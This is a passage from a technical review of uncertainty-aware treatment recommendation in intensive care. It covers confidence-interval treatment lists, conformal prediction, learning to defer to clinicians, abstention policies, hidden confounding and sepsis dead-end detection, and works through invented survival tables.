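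The rule is easy to apply to the invented table. The Wilson formula is a common way to compute a 95% interval for a proportion. The last column gives the bootstrap interval, which contains the middle 95% of resampled survival rates.

| Action | Survivors / patients | Wilson interval | Bootstrap interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 320 / 400 | 0.758 to 0.836 | 0.76 to 0.84 |
| B | 234 / 300 | 0.730 to 0.823 | 0.73 to 0.83 |
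| C | 70 / 100 | 0.604 to 0.781 | 0.61 to 0.79 |
| D | 6 / 8 | 0.409 to 0.929 | 0.38 to 1.00 |
| E | 3 / 3 | 0.438 to 1.000 | 1.00 to 1.00 |

With the Wilson intervals, the highest lower bound is A's 0.758. Every upper bound reaches it, so the rule keeps all five treatments. (The more cautious exact method puts E's lower limit at 0.29 instead of 0.44, and keeps the same five.)

The rule handles E well. Its three survivors out of three put it on the list but don't rule out any other treatment. E would need 20 survivors out of 20 before its lower bound exceeded A's upper bound.

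C is more doubtful. It is ten points below A, and the standard error of that difference is about five points, so a direct comparison would narrowly rule it out at the 5% level. Checking whether the two intervals overlap is a less sensitive test, and it leaves C on the list. The clinician still has all five options, so the list hasn't narrowed the choice.

More patients would shorten the list. With ten times as many and the same survival rates for A to D, C drops out. With a hundred times as many, B and D drop out too. The rule has no margin, so given enough data it removes B for being two points worse, even if most patients would accept that difference for a milder drug. A rule combining the two approaches would drop a treatment only when the data show it to be worse by more than an agreed margin. At a margin of 5%, B would stay on the list however many patients were added.

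### Three survivors out of three

With the bootstrap intervals, the same rule gives nearly the opposite answer. All three of E's patients survived, so every sample drawn from them gives an estimated survival of 1.00, and E's interval is that single point. This is the highest lower bound. D's is the only other interval that reaches it, because about 10% of the samples drawn from D's eight patients contain no deaths. The rule therefore discards A, B and C and keeps D and E, the treatments given to 11 of the 811 patients.

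Liu and colleagues explain that an action with few observations and mixed outcomes gets high uncertainty, while an action with more uniform outcomes gets lower uncertainty. Uniform outcomes are informative when they come from hundreds of patients, but they are often due to chance when there are only three.

Resampling the whole state instead of each treatment separately doesn't help much. About 5% of the resampled datasets would contain nobody who received E, but in all the others the survival rate for E would still be 1.00. In a real sepsis model, E's value would also depend on the states that follow, whose values vary between runs, so its interval would have some width but would still be too narrow.

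A minimum count removes E from the table, but a treatment with eight survivors out of eight would meet the minimum and have the same zero-width interval. The Wilson interval avoids this problem because its width depends on the number of patients even when nobody has died.

### Marking a treatment down for being uncertain

When evidence is thin, some designers lower an uncertain treatment's score instead of listing more treatments. Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2022) did this for sepsis in *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control*. They used hourly decisions and only nine actions, so that each action had enough data. To measure uncertainty, they trained a group of neural networks on resampled patients and looked at how much the networks disagreed. They also trained a separate network to imitate the clinicians.

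Each action gets a preference score that combines its expected value with the probability that a clinician would choose it, minus a penalty for uncertainty. The user sets the size of the penalty and how much weight to give the learned values relative to the clinicians' habits. Different settings led to different recommendations for the same patient.

The networks' outputs differed more for patients who later died, and the differences grew as death approached. The outputs also differed more where data were sparse. A rule that lists more treatments when the outputs differ would therefore tend to give dying patients the most options, whereas a penalty for such differences would tend to favour treatments with more data.

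Agreement between the networks is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all learned from records with the same gap. The records did not show when a family and the doctors had decided to stop life-prolonging treatment, and resampling could not reveal that omission. The networks consistently recommended vasopressors for patients close to death, although clinicians had given these drugs to such patients only about 40% of the time. Requiring more of the networks to agree, or using a different learning algorithm, made little difference.

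### Conformal prediction

Both the greatest-lower-bound rule and the uncertainty penalty require a measure of how precise the estimates are, which is difficult to work out for a flexible model. Conformal prediction avoids this problem by checking how a trained model performs on patients who were not in its training data.

Suppose a doctor wants a short list of the bacteria that may be causing an infection, and wants the right one to be on it 90% of the time. The procedure has four steps:

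1. Train a model on some of the records to give each possible bacterium a probability.
2. Take 99 other patients whose laboratory results are known. For each, compute a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right bacterium. A high score means that the model did badly.
3. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest. Say it is 0.85.
4. For a new patient, list every bacterium with a score of at most 0.85, meaning a probability of at least 0.15.

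If the new patient comes from the same population as the 99, the new score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions in the ranking. The right bacterium is on the list if that score is no higher than the 90th smallest, which has a 90% chance of happening. This holds even for a bad model, but a bad model has high scores, which raise the cut-off and make the lists longer. The 90% is an average, and the lists can miss the right bacterium much more often in a small group of unusual patients.

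*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) surveys how researchers have applied these methods to decisions from past records. Several of its examples give a range for a number, such as a treatment's effect on an individual or the result of a new policy. Listing treatments is harder, because step 2 requires patients for whom the right treatment is known.

### Calibrating without the right answers

No test can identify the best treatment for a patient the way a laboratory test can identify a bacterium. The data include only each patient's outcome under the treatment they received. Even if the patient survived, another treatment might have worked as well or better.

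Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues replace the missing answers with guesses. They split the data into three parts. On the first, they train an ordinary policy that names one treatment, and on the second a model μ̂(x, a) of the outcome under each treatment. The policy then labels every patient in the third part with its guess at the best treatment, and these labels go into the calibration. The score of a treatment is how far its predicted outcome falls behind the best of the others:

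s(x, a) = max μ̂(x, a′) − μ̂(x, a), over the other treatments a′

The treatment with the best predicted outcome has a negative score, and the rest have positive ones. For 90% statistical coverage, the cut-off q is roughly the 90th percentile of the labels' scores, and the list contains every treatment with s(x, a) ≤ q.

The guesses will sometimes be wrong. If the policy and the outcome model make the same mistakes, the labels fit the model better than the true best treatments would, which makes the cut-off too low and the lists too short. To counter this, Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues replace a fraction r of the labels with treatments drawn at random. Random treatments usually have worse predicted outcomes, so they raise the cut-off and lengthen the lists.

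The invented table shows how much depends on r. The example assumes that a minimum count has removed E, all the calibration patients are in this one state, and the policy labels each of them A. The scores are −0.02 for A, 0.02 for B, 0.05 for D and 0.10 for C.

| Share of random labels, r | Cut-off q | List |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.02 | A |
| 0.15 | 0.02 | A, B |
| 0.30 | 0.05 | A, B, D |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | A, B, C, D |

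This calculation doesn't use the number of patients behind each estimate. D joins the list before C because its estimated survival is higher, although only eight patients received it. The method is therefore a margin rule that lists every treatment whose predicted outcome is within a calibrated margin of the best. The margin is the same for all patients, so having few similar cases in the records doesn't lengthen a patient's list.

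Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues prove that the method reaches the intended statistical coverage under three conditions. Random treatments must tend to have higher scores than both the policy's guesses and the true best treatments. The distribution of scores must have no jump at the cut-off. And r, the share of labels that are random, must exceed the smallest value that puts the cut-off high enough for the true best treatments. Nobody can compute that value, because doing so requires knowing the best treatments. Setting r to 1 is always safe, but then every label is random and the lists tend to be long.

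In practice, they suggest choosing the r that gives the best estimated outcomes for the lists, and they acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee statistical coverage. They also offer a version of the theorem without random labels, but it requires the outcome model to rank all treatments correctly for every patient, which they call difficult to verify. If the model met this requirement, a list would be largely unnecessary because the model's first choice would always be right.

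### Simulated patients and a fertility dataset

Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues checked the lists against the truth in a simulation with four treatments, using 10,000 simulated patients for training and 5,000 for testing. For about 64% of patients, treatments 1 and 2 were equally good and better than the rest. For the others, treatment 3 was best, so a perfect list would contain 1.64 treatments on average. They aimed for 90% statistical coverage.

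| Method | Average length of list | Statistical coverage | Exactly right when 1 and 2 tie | Exactly right when 3 is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong policy, one treatment | 1.00 | 96% | 0% | 99% |
| Conformal, strong policy, r = 0 | 1.49 | 97% | 70% | 99% |
| Conformal, strong policy, r = 0.1 | 1.63 | 98% | 84% | 97% |
| Greatest lower bound, linear model | 1.62 | 97% | 81% | 100% |
| Greatest lower bound, forest model | 2.64 | 100% | 31% | 18% |
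| Weak policy, one treatment | 1.00 | 35% | 0% | 100% |
| Conformal, weak policy | 3.45 | 100% | 0% | 29% |

Statistical coverage is a poor guide to whether a list is useful. The strong policy reached 96% coverage with a single treatment, because naming either of two tied treatments counts as a success. The weak policy went from 35% to 100% by listing an average of 3.45 of the four treatments. The exact-match columns are more informative, and the conformal lists from the strong policy and the linear version of the greatest-lower-bound rule did well on that measure.

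That linear version did much worse in a second simulation, where the best treatment depended on the measurements in a way that a linear model couldn't capture. When only one treatment was best, it gave exactly the right list for 11% of patients in one group and 6% in another. Conformal lists based on the strong policy, with r = 0.15, were exactly right for at least 92% of patients in every group. The greatest-lower-bound rule relies on its intervals, which can be misleading if they come from the wrong kind of model.

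Both simulations were much easier than sepsis. The right treatment improved the outcome by 2 or 3 units, while random variation had a standard deviation of 0.1. In the invented table, A improves survival over B by 0.02, while a single patient's outcome, survival or death, has a standard deviation of about 0.4. The simulated doctors also gave every treatment at least 15% of the time. The experiments therefore show that the methods can find ties when data are plentiful, but not how they handle treatments that hardly anyone has received, such as D and E.

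The real fertility data covered 18,538 cycles of ovarian stimulation from several clinics, with six dose levels of the hormone gonadotropin. The outcome to maximise was the number of follicles. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues built conformal lists with r at 0, 0.3 and 0.6, and most patients had several doses on their list. As r fell, the high doses dropped off the lists and the middle ones stayed, which the researchers see as support for a recent trend towards lower doses.

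Lowering the cut-off always removes the treatment with the worst predicted outcome first, so doses leave the list in the order the outcome model ranks them, from worst to best. The model therefore predicted fewer follicles at high doses. That may be right, but doctors tend to give high doses to women whose ovaries respond poorly. If the records leave out part of what the doctor knew, high doses will look worse than they are.

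The lists offered a choice that a single recommendation would not have. Always picking the lowest listed dose reduced the estimated level of estradiol, a hormone linked to dangerous overstimulation of the ovaries, and only slightly reduced the estimated number of follicles. Both estimates come from the records, because no clinic had used the lists.

### A guarantee about what clinicians do

All these methods handle one decision per patient, and so does the researchers' other application, which concerns transfusion after trauma. *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification in Mechanical Ventilation Treatment* (Eghbali, Alhanai and Ghassemi, 2024) applies conformal prediction to a sequence of decisions in intensive care. Its system, ConformalDQN, chooses ventilator settings every four hours during the first 72 hours. The study used data from 29,270 patients in MIMIC-IV and 343 actions, which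 combine seven levels each of breath volume, airway pressure and oxygen concentration.

ConformalDQN learns two things at once, the value of each action and the probability that clinicians would choose it. Its training minimises the sum of three terms:

- the error in the action values, computed by double Q-learning, which uses one network to pick the next action and another to value it so as to reduce overestimation
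- a penalty for giving a low probability to the action that the clinician took
- a penalty on extreme outputs, to prevent overconfident probabilities

The calibration follows the same four steps as for the bacteria, with the clinician's recorded action as the right answer. The score is 1 minus the probability of that action, and the cut-off comes from 23,605 time windows from 2,927 separate patients. Eghbali and colleagues got their best results at a level of 85%. Actions whose probability is high enough form a "confident" set. The system recommends the setting with the highest value in that set and does not show the clinician the others.

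Calibrating on clinicians' actions avoids having to know the best treatment, but the guarantee then applies to whatever clinicians chose, good or bad. Eghbali and colleagues nevertheless describe the covered action as "an optimal behavioral action". The set contains the clinician's own choice about 85% of the time, but this doesn't establish how often it contains the best treatment. In effect, the system masks rare actions, as Sun and Tang do, but sets the threshold by calibration instead of by hand.

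The more serious flaw is that ConformalDQN considers every action when none passes the filter. If clinicians' choices in some state vary so much that every action has a low probability, the confident set is empty, and the system picks the action with the highest estimated value among all 343. It can therefore choose the most overestimated action when no action is familiar, although Eghbali and colleagues say that it is more cautious in unfamiliar situations. Giving no recommendation would be safer, as would falling back on the most common setting.

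Eghbali and colleagues estimated 90-day survival for three policies. They learned each policy's value from the records and then looked up how often patients with similar values had survived under their doctors' care.

| Policy | Estimated value | Estimated 90-day survival |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.491 | 74.9% |
| DeepVent, an earlier system | 0.581 | 81.7% |
| ConformalDQN | 0.639 | 83.9% |

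If the last figure were right, better ventilator settings alone would prevent more than a third of deaths. An effect that large is a reason to doubt the estimate before crediting the policy. The discount factor of 0.75 adds to the doubt. In the first window of a full 18-window record, the reward for survival at the end is discounted to less than 1% of its full value, so training there depends mostly on short-term changes in a severity score.

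The system's action values also correlated more strongly with death than those of its competitors (−0.56, against −0.43 and −0.41). This shows that the values reflect how ill patients are, but not that the system recommends the right treatment. In a test on patients with extreme measurements, plain double Q-learning predicted values above 1, the highest possible, while ConformalDQN's predictions stayed below 1. DeepVent also met this minimum requirement of avoiding impossible values.

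Any conformal method faces a further problem when decisions are repeated. The calibration assumes that new patients resemble the old ones, but a policy that changes the treatment also changes the condition patients will be in four hours later. *Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets* (2026) addresses this for systems that recommend films and short videos. Its method measures how large the sets are and how often they keep the right items in the situations its own filtering leads to, and it keeps adjusting the cut-off as new responses come in. A hospital could do the same only by using the policy on patients.

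## The case for handing the decision back to the clinician

A list of every treatment, like the one the greatest-lower-bound rule gave for the invented table, does not help a doctor choose. The simpler alternative is for the system to abstain, which means giving no recommendation for that patient at that time. With deferral, the designers also include the expected result of the clinician's decision in the calculation, so the system leaves the decision to the clinician when the clinician is likely to do better.

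When treatment involves a sequence of decisions, the timing of the handover also matters. If a system defers to the clinician only after its advice has visibly failed, the patient is sicker by then and has fewer good treatments left.

### Deferring now or one step later

Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, propose a method for this problem, called Sequential Learning-to-Defer. They consider a hospital that receives a policy learned elsewhere and is not allowed to change it much, for example because of regulation. The hospital uses records of its own patients and its clinicians' decisions to work out when to follow the policy and when to leave the decision to the clinicians.

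At each step the method compares two plans. In one, the policy decides now and the clinician can take over from the next step. In the other, the clinician decides now. From the next step on, both plans follow the same mixture of policy and clinician, so any difference in value comes from who decides at this step. The system defers if

P( V_policy now(s) < V_clinician now(s) − c ) > τ

Here c is the cost of a deferral, in the same units as the value, and τ (tau) is the highest acceptable chance that the policy does worse by more than that cost. The probability is there because nobody knows exactly how patients respond to treatment. The calculation runs as follows:

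1. Draw 200 possible versions of the patient dynamics, meaning the probabilities of moving from one condition to another under each treatment. Versions that fit the hospital's records well turn up more often.
2. Start at the last time step and compute the value of both plans in every version.
3. Count the share of versions in which the policy does worse by more than c. If the share exceeds τ, mark that state and time for deferral.
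4. Move one step back and repeat, using the deferrals already marked.

Working backwards lets the system defer before anything has gone wrong. Joshi and colleagues show this in a small artificial problem with eight states, where one state carries a penalty of −5 and the others a reward of +1. The learned policy makes bad choices in three of the harmless states, which raises the chance of reaching the penalty later. With c at zero, a version of the method that considers only the next reward defers in the penalty state, too late to avoid the penalty. The full method defers earlier, in the three states that lead there.

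Joshi and colleagues recommend a smaller c, the penalty for deferring to the clinician, in critical care than in chronic disease, because it trades a patient's outcome against the clinician's time. Any penalty is hard to justify in intensive care, where the clinician is responsible for the patient anyway and a system that only gives advice saves them little work when it recommends a treatment.

### What the tests found

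Joshi and colleagues tested the method on the artificial problem, a diabetes simulator and two HIV problems. None of the data came from intensive care. The table gives the value each method reached, with the share of decisions it deferred in brackets. Values can be compared only within a column.

| Method | Artificial | Diabetes | HIV, case 1 | HIV, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential Learning-to-Defer | 8.03 (51%) | 36.93 (40%) | 14.79 (34%) | 8.75 (46%) |
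| Same, looking one step ahead | 5.58 (100%) | 36.82 (41%) | 9.67 (53%) | 4.59 (34%) |
| Same, assuming dynamics never change | 5.59 (100%) | 34.33 (100%) | 11.02 (63%) | 4.29 (32%) |
| Same, with one draw instead of 200 | 8.01 (51%) | 36.68 (30%) | 9.31 (52%) | 6.49 (37%) |
| Earlier method for single decisions | 5.73 (100%) | 35.39 (33%) | 3.33 (40%) | 4.97 (36%) |
| Expert policy alone | 5.49 | 34.24 | 14.12 | 5.63 |
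| Learned policy alone | −1.80 | 13.20 | 5.84 | 3.29 |

In the first HIV case, the combination reached 14.79, compared with 14.12 for the expert policy and 5.84 for the learned one. The margins of error for 14.79 and 14.12 overlap, so the advantage over the expert may be chance. A safer reading is that the combination did about as well as the expert while deferring to the expert on 34% of decisions. In the second case, the combination was clearly better than either policy alone.

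The best evidence that timing matters comes from the earlier method for single decisions. When Joshi and colleagues adapted it to switch between the same two policies, it scored 3.33 in the first HIV case, worse than using either policy throughout. Deferring at the wrong moments can evidently be worse than never deferring. This is plausible in HIV treatment because a virus that becomes resistant to one drug may also resist related drugs, which would limit every later choice.

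These tests used stand-ins for human experts. In the diabetes test, the "clinician" was another learned policy with some random choices added. In the HIV tests, it was a course of treatment taken from medical guidelines or proposed by the team's clinical collaborators. The HIV records are real and cover 32,960 patients, but the values come from simulated patients in a model fitted to patient records. Joshi and colleagues warn that errors in that model would bias the results.

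They also report each method at its best setting, which for their own method means the best of 66 combinations of c and τ. A hospital could not choose its settings this way because it would need to know the outcomes first.

The method would also be hard to apply to sepsis because it estimates separate dynamics for every time step. In the AI Clinician's model, that would again leave fewer than one recorded decision per combination, so the 200 draws would depend mostly on the designers' initial assumptions.

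### The deferral rule on the five actions

The invented table has a single decision, so the rule depends only on how likely the recommended treatment is to do worse than the clinicians. If we assume that every survival rate between 0 and 1 was equally likely before any data, and fix the clinicians' value at their average of 0.78, we can calculate this probability. For E, with three survivors out of three, the chance that the true survival rate is below x is x⁴, which is 0.37 at x = 0.78.

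| Recommended action | Survivors / patients | Chance of doing worse, c = 0 | Chance of doing worse by more than 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 320 / 400 | 0.18 | under 0.01 |
| B | 234 / 300 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| C | 70 / 100 | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| D | 6 / 8 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| E | 3 / 3 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

With τ at 0.5 and c at zero, the system relays a recommendation of E, which is based on three patients. But it defers to the clinician if the policy recommends B, which is based on 300 patients and has nearly the same survival as A. At τ = 0.5, even two survivors out of two patients would be enough for the system to relay a recommendation.

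A stricter threshold of 0.2 helps because the rule then blocks E and allows A, though a record of six survivors out of six would still pass. Joshi and colleagues tuned the threshold to 0.2 and 0.4 in their tests, and E passes at 0.4.

The rule also doesn't account for how much worse a treatment might be. If A turns out worse than the clinicians, the average shortfall is about one percentage point, compared with 16 points if E does. Setting c above zero doesn't correct this, because it loosens the requirement for every treatment, including E.

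Holding the clinicians' value fixed is a simplification, because the real procedure recalculates it in every draw. About half of the clinicians' patients received A, so the recalculated value rises and falls with A's, and the chance that A does worse than the clinicians drops to about 0.07. The chance for E stays at 0.37 because hardly any clinician chose it.

### Keeping the usual treatment unless the data favour another

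Sonabend-W, Lu and colleagues (2020) took a cautious approach with sepsis records in *Expert-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Offline Policy Learning and Evaluation*. Their policy follows the treatment clinicians most often chose in a state unless a statistical test favours another. For the test, it samples many possible models of how patients respond to treatment. It uses half of them to choose the treatment that looks best, by vote, and the other half to estimate the probability that this treatment is no better than the usual one. The policy switches only if that probability is below a threshold α, which the researchers set at 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1.

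In the invented table, E wins the vote because it has the highest survival rate in about 55% of draws. The chance that E is no better than A is 0.41, so the policy keeps A at all three settings. At α = 0.05, E would replace A only if all 13 of its patients survived.

However, the system never abstains. Where the evidence is weak, it recommends the most common treatment, which only 49% of patients in this table received. A clinician with a good reason to choose B would see advice to give A, and could not tell whether that advice was based on evidence or on common practice.

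Sonabend-W and colleagues studied 12,991 sepsis stays in MIMIC-III, each with ten four-hour steps. They used 1,000 states, 25 actions and a reward based on a score of organ failure. Their policy hardly ever departed from the clinicians' usual choices, and its estimated value was about the same as theirs. Several standard methods that departed more often scored worse. The researchers concluded that a policy learned from these records cannot do better than the clinicians. This is unsurprising, because there were only about four training decisions for each pair of state and action. The comparison also relies on the researchers' own model of the patients, which is least reliable for the rare treatments that the other methods chose.

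Sonabend-W and colleagues give an example of a rarely visited state in which the value estimates for the best-looking treatment and the usual one overlapped almost completely. They suggest that a physician could see that all the actions lead to similar scores, and then choose the one with the lowest risk of side effects. But they also report that the estimates were imprecise because the state was rare. They therefore mistake a lack of data for evidence that the treatments are equivalent, when the treatments may differ considerably.

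They prove a bound on how far the policy falls short of the same testing rule applied with the true dynamics. Leaving out a constant, the total expected shortfall over T patients is at most

H × S × √(A × T × log(S × A × T))

for H time steps, S states and A actions. The shortfall per patient therefore shrinks as patients are added, whatever α is. For the sepsis data, with about 10,400 training patients and a constant of 1, the bound comes to roughly 2,200 per patient. Ten steps with rewards between 0 and 1 can never add up to more than 10, so the bound says nothing useful about a dataset of this size.

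### Advice only where clinicians disagree

Sonabend-W and colleagues explain that their test keeps the guideline treatment in states where nearly all doctors follow it, because the alternatives are rare and their estimated values uncertain. Where doctors disagree, the records contain many patients on each treatment, so the test has a chance of finding a better one.

In the 2021 study of decision points in hypotension, the system gives advice only where clinicians' practice diverges. The reasoning is sound, though limited. If every clinician gives the same treatment in some situation, we can't tell from the records whether another would have been better. A system that gives no advice in those situations also interrupts clinicians less often.

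Such a system can't correct a mistake that every clinician makes. How well it works also depends on why clinicians disagree. If they treat similar patients differently, the variation works a little like an experiment. But if they are responding to differences between patients that the records miss, a learned policy is most likely to go wrong where they disagree. Disagreement also doesn't guarantee enough data, since some of the study's groups were very small.

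### A bonus for abstaining

Joshi's and Sonabend-W's methods both need an estimate of how well the clinicians do. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by assigning abstention a chosen value. It considers a setting with two treatments and one decision per patient. If the policy abstains, it receives the reward that a coin toss between the treatments would have given, plus a bonus p.

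The size of the bonus determines when abstaining is better than choosing a treatment. Suppose that in patients of some kind, the two treatments have average outcomes g₁ and g₀, which differ by Δ.

- Abstaining earns (g₁ + g₀)/2 + p.
- The better treatment earns (g₁ + g₀)/2 + |Δ|/2.

Abstaining is better when p > |Δ|/2, that is, when the difference between the treatments is smaller than 2p. (Sawarni and colleagues informally describe the cut-off as p, but under their definitions it is 2p.) For A and B, which differ by 0.02, the policy abstains if the bonus is above 0.01. For A and C, which differ by 0.10, the bonus must exceed 0.05.

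The bonus is artificial, and it is accurate only if clinicians' choices raise survival by p over a coin toss. Among the patients who received A or C, 78% survived, while a coin toss between the two would give 75%, so the accurate bonus is 0.03. That is less than 0.05, so recommending A is still better.

Sawarni and colleagues also justify the bonus without relying on clinicians. They allow for future outcomes to differ from those in the records by up to some amount, because the population or the rest of the care may have changed. In the worst case, committing to one treatment exposes the patient to the whole of that change, while a coin toss exposes them to half of it. Maximising the worst-case outcome is then equivalent to using a bonus of half the possible change. With this bonus, the policy abstains whenever the treatments' outcomes in the records differ by less than the possible change.

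The learning algorithm searches a set of simple rules, such as short decision trees, without estimating Δ for individual patients. It splits the data in half. On the first half, it finds the best-scoring rule and every rival whose score is too close to the best to distinguish. For each rival, it makes a version that abstains wherever the rival and the best-scoring rule disagree. On the second half, it picks the version with the highest value, including the bonus. A patient therefore gets no recommendation when two rules that fit the data about equally well would treat that patient differently.

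The main guarantee compares this policy with the best rule in the set that never abstains. With probability at least 1 − δ, its shortfall is at most a constant times

[ d × log(n/d) + log(1/δ) ] / ( p × n × κ² )

where n is the number of patients, d measures how complicated the rules are, and κ is the smallest probability with which any patient received either treatment. A hundred times as many patients cut this bound nearly a hundredfold. Without abstention the usual guarantee shrinks with the square root of n, so the same increase cuts it only about tenfold.

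The improvement depends on counting the bonus. If every abstention turns into an actual coin toss, the policy has only the slower guarantee.

Rare treatments weaken the bound much further. If one treatment went to only 0.4% of patients, as E did, the bound is more than 15,000 times as large as with an even split. The theorem also assumes that the records contain everything that influenced both treatment and outcome.

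In simulations with synthetic data, Sawarni and colleagues used an existing policy wherever their method abstained, and adopted the combined policy only if it passed a test on separate data. A simpler method without abstention did better with up to 500 patients, but with 1,000 or more, theirs improved on the existing policy more often and by a larger margin.

### When clinicians know more than the records contain

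If the records contained everything that clinicians use, the clinicians' average result in a state would be a weighted average of the treatments' values, so at least one treatment would do as well or better. Deferring to the clinician would then only protect against misidentifying that treatment, and with enough data it would be unnecessary.

A clinician at the bedside learns things that nobody enters in the database, such as how a patient looks or what the family has said. If this information affects both the treatment and the outcome, it causes hidden confounding, which biases comparisons between treatments in the recorded data. The best argument for deferring to the clinician is that they have this information and the policy lacks it.

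A common way to allow for hidden confounding is to assume a limit on its strength. The marginal sensitivity model assumes that what the clinician knows but the data don't record multiplies or divides the odds of receiving a treatment by at most a factor Λ (lambda). When Λ = 1, there is no hidden confounding. For larger values, the data give a range for each treatment's average outcome instead of one number. *Quantifying Ignorance in Individual-Level Causal-Effect Estimates under Hidden Confounding* (2021) uses a rule that recommends one of two treatments if the range for the difference between them excludes zero, and otherwise defers to the clinician.

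A little hidden information could explain the survival difference between A and C in the invented table. Of 500 patients, 80% received A, and their survival rate was ten percentage points higher than that of the patients who received C. Leaving chance aside, the rule recommends A up to Λ = 1.5 and defers to the clinician beyond it. At Λ = 1.5, the data fit perfectly with the treatments making no difference. In that case, 390 patients were going to survive and 110 were going to die under either treatment, and clinicians gave A to 82% of the first group and 73% of the second. Clinicians would produce the whole difference if they recognized patients in trouble slightly better than the database allows and gave those patients C a little more often. For A and B, the limit is only 1.1.

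The 2021 paper tested the rule on data about infants, with simulated outcomes and one variable hidden from the model. The error rate of the recommendations fell as the system deferred more patients, and deferring for both hidden confounding and sparse data worked better than deferring for confounding alone. *B-Learner* (2023), which describes a newer way to calculate the ranges, repeats the experiment with the same measure. A lower error rate does not show that patients do better overall, because their outcomes also depend on how the expert treats the deferred patients.

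Ghoummaid and Shalit (2024), in *When to Act and When to Ask*, object that the simple rule takes no account of where the expert is strong or weak. They assign a cost to each option and train a policy to choose the cheapest. The cost of recommending a treatment is the most that the patient could lose by it, which is the top of the other treatment's range minus the bottom of its own. The cost of deferring uses what happened to the patient under the clinician's choice:

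deferral cost = (bottom of the range for the treatment not given) − (the patient's outcome)

Ghoummaid and Shalit call this the conservative version. The optimistic version uses the top of the range, which makes deferring more expensive. With Λ at 1.5, the range is 0.78 to 0.81 for A and 0.58 to 0.78 for C, which gives these average costs:

| Option | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Recommend A | 0.00 |
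| Recommend C | 0.23 |
| Defer, conservative version | −0.16 |
| Defer, optimistic version | 0.01 |

Given the same data and the same assumption about confounding, the conservative policy defers and the optimistic one recommends A. The conservative version favours the clinician by comparing the clinician's results with the worst case for the alternative, and the policy's recommendation with the best case. Ghoummaid and Shalit leave the choice between the two versions to the designer. They prove that the combined system does better than either the expert or the model alone if the ranges are accurate enough, and support this with synthetic and partly synthetic data.

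Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Target for Learning to Defer Under Hidden Confounding*, criticise the use of individual outcomes. In the example, a patient who received A and survived contributes a deferral cost of −0.42, and one who died contributes 0.58, although they may have differed only in luck. Luck averages out over hundreds of patients, but not over three. Li and colleagues instead make deferral more likely the more the two ranges overlap. This is less sensitive to chance, but it removes the only term that measured how well the clinician did. Overlap shows that the records can't separate the treatments, but the clinician may not be able to either.

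These methods handle a single decision between two treatments. Λ is also a guess, because by definition the data don't contain the hidden information. Ghoummaid and Shalit note that designers can adjust Λ to get the deferral rate they want. That may suit a busy ward, but Λ then reflects the workload instead of a belief about what clinicians know.

### If the clinician does no better

Deferral helps a patient only if the clinician chooses better than the policy would have. The cases a system hands back may be hard for the clinician too. If two treatments look the same because the patient is likely to die on either, the clinician's judgement can't improve the result. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the expert is better in some situations, and that a biased expert makes deferral biased too.

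The objection is weaker against a system that gives advice than against one that acts. If clinicians treat the deferred patients as they do now, those patients are no worse off than without the system, though the designers can't count them as a success. The designers can use the records to see how patients in the deferred states fared under their clinicians, so they need off-policy evaluation only to estimate how those patients would have fared under the policy. Reporting both figures for the deferred states, next to the overall value, would show whether the deferrals were worth making.

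The condition that clinicians carry on as before is doubtful, though. *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity* (2020) describes learning to defer as treating the human as a fixed decision-maker who does not learn. Joshi and colleagues similarly assume that clinicians follow the recorded behaviour policy after a deferral, and Ghoummaid and Shalit use the treatment the patient actually received. A doctor who has followed the system's advice for several hours may decide differently than they would have without it. They might take a deferral as a warning that the patient is unusual, or as a sign that the choice doesn't matter.

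Full deferral can also leave more of the decision to the clinician than necessary. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues treat it as an extreme kind of set-valued policy, one that lists either a single treatment or all of them. When there are 25 treatments, a policy could also list any number from 2 to 24, a middle ground that doesn't exist when there are only two treatments.

In the invented table, deferring leaves all five treatments open, and 78.1% of patients survive if clinicians choose as before. If clinicians see only A and B and choose between them in the old proportions, an estimated 79.1% survive, about one more per hundred patients. This estimate assumes that clinicians had no special reason to give C to the patients who got it. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues calculate the value of a list of treatments as if someone picked from it at random. They prove that this gives a lower bound on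 the list's true value if clinicians choose better than chance.

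## The case for warning only against treatments likely to do harm

A system can also narrow the choice by removing the treatments most likely to kill and leaving the rest to the clinician. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, argue that this is a more realistic aim for a system that learns from hospital records. To warn against a treatment, the system needs only enough patients who received it and did badly, whereas to name the best treatment it has to know how every alternative would have turned out. Microsoft's *Using reinforcement learning to identify high-risk states and treatments in healthcare*, a plain-language account of the work, calls the usual goal of supporting the best possible outcome "an infeasible objective".

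Sepsis is a natural place to try warning only against treatments likely to do harm, because some sepsis treatments can make a patient worse, as MIT News noted in its report on the study.

### Dead-ends and the security condition

A dead-end is a state from which the patient will die whatever anyone does. In a rescue state, the patient is certain to recover if clinicians choose the right treatment at every step. Many patients are in neither kind of state.

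A patient may die long after entering a dead-end. Fatemi and colleagues illustrate this with a maze called Life-Gate, which has an invisible zone near the exits that represent death. Once the player enters the zone, each step either leaves them in place or pushes them towards death, whichever move they try. The best time for a warning is just before the player enters the zone, when a different move would still help.

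To keep a policy out of dead-ends, Fatemi and colleagues limit how often it may choose a dangerous treatment. Write P_D(s, a) for the chance that treatment a in state s leads to a dead-end, F_D(s, a) for the chance that the patient dies before the next decision, and π(a | s) for the probability that the policy chooses a. The security condition requires, for every λ between 0 and 1, that

if P_D(s, a) + F_D(s, a) ≥ λ, then π(a | s) ≤ 1 − λ

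If a treatment leads to death or a dead-end 80% of the time, the policy may choose it at most 20% of the time.

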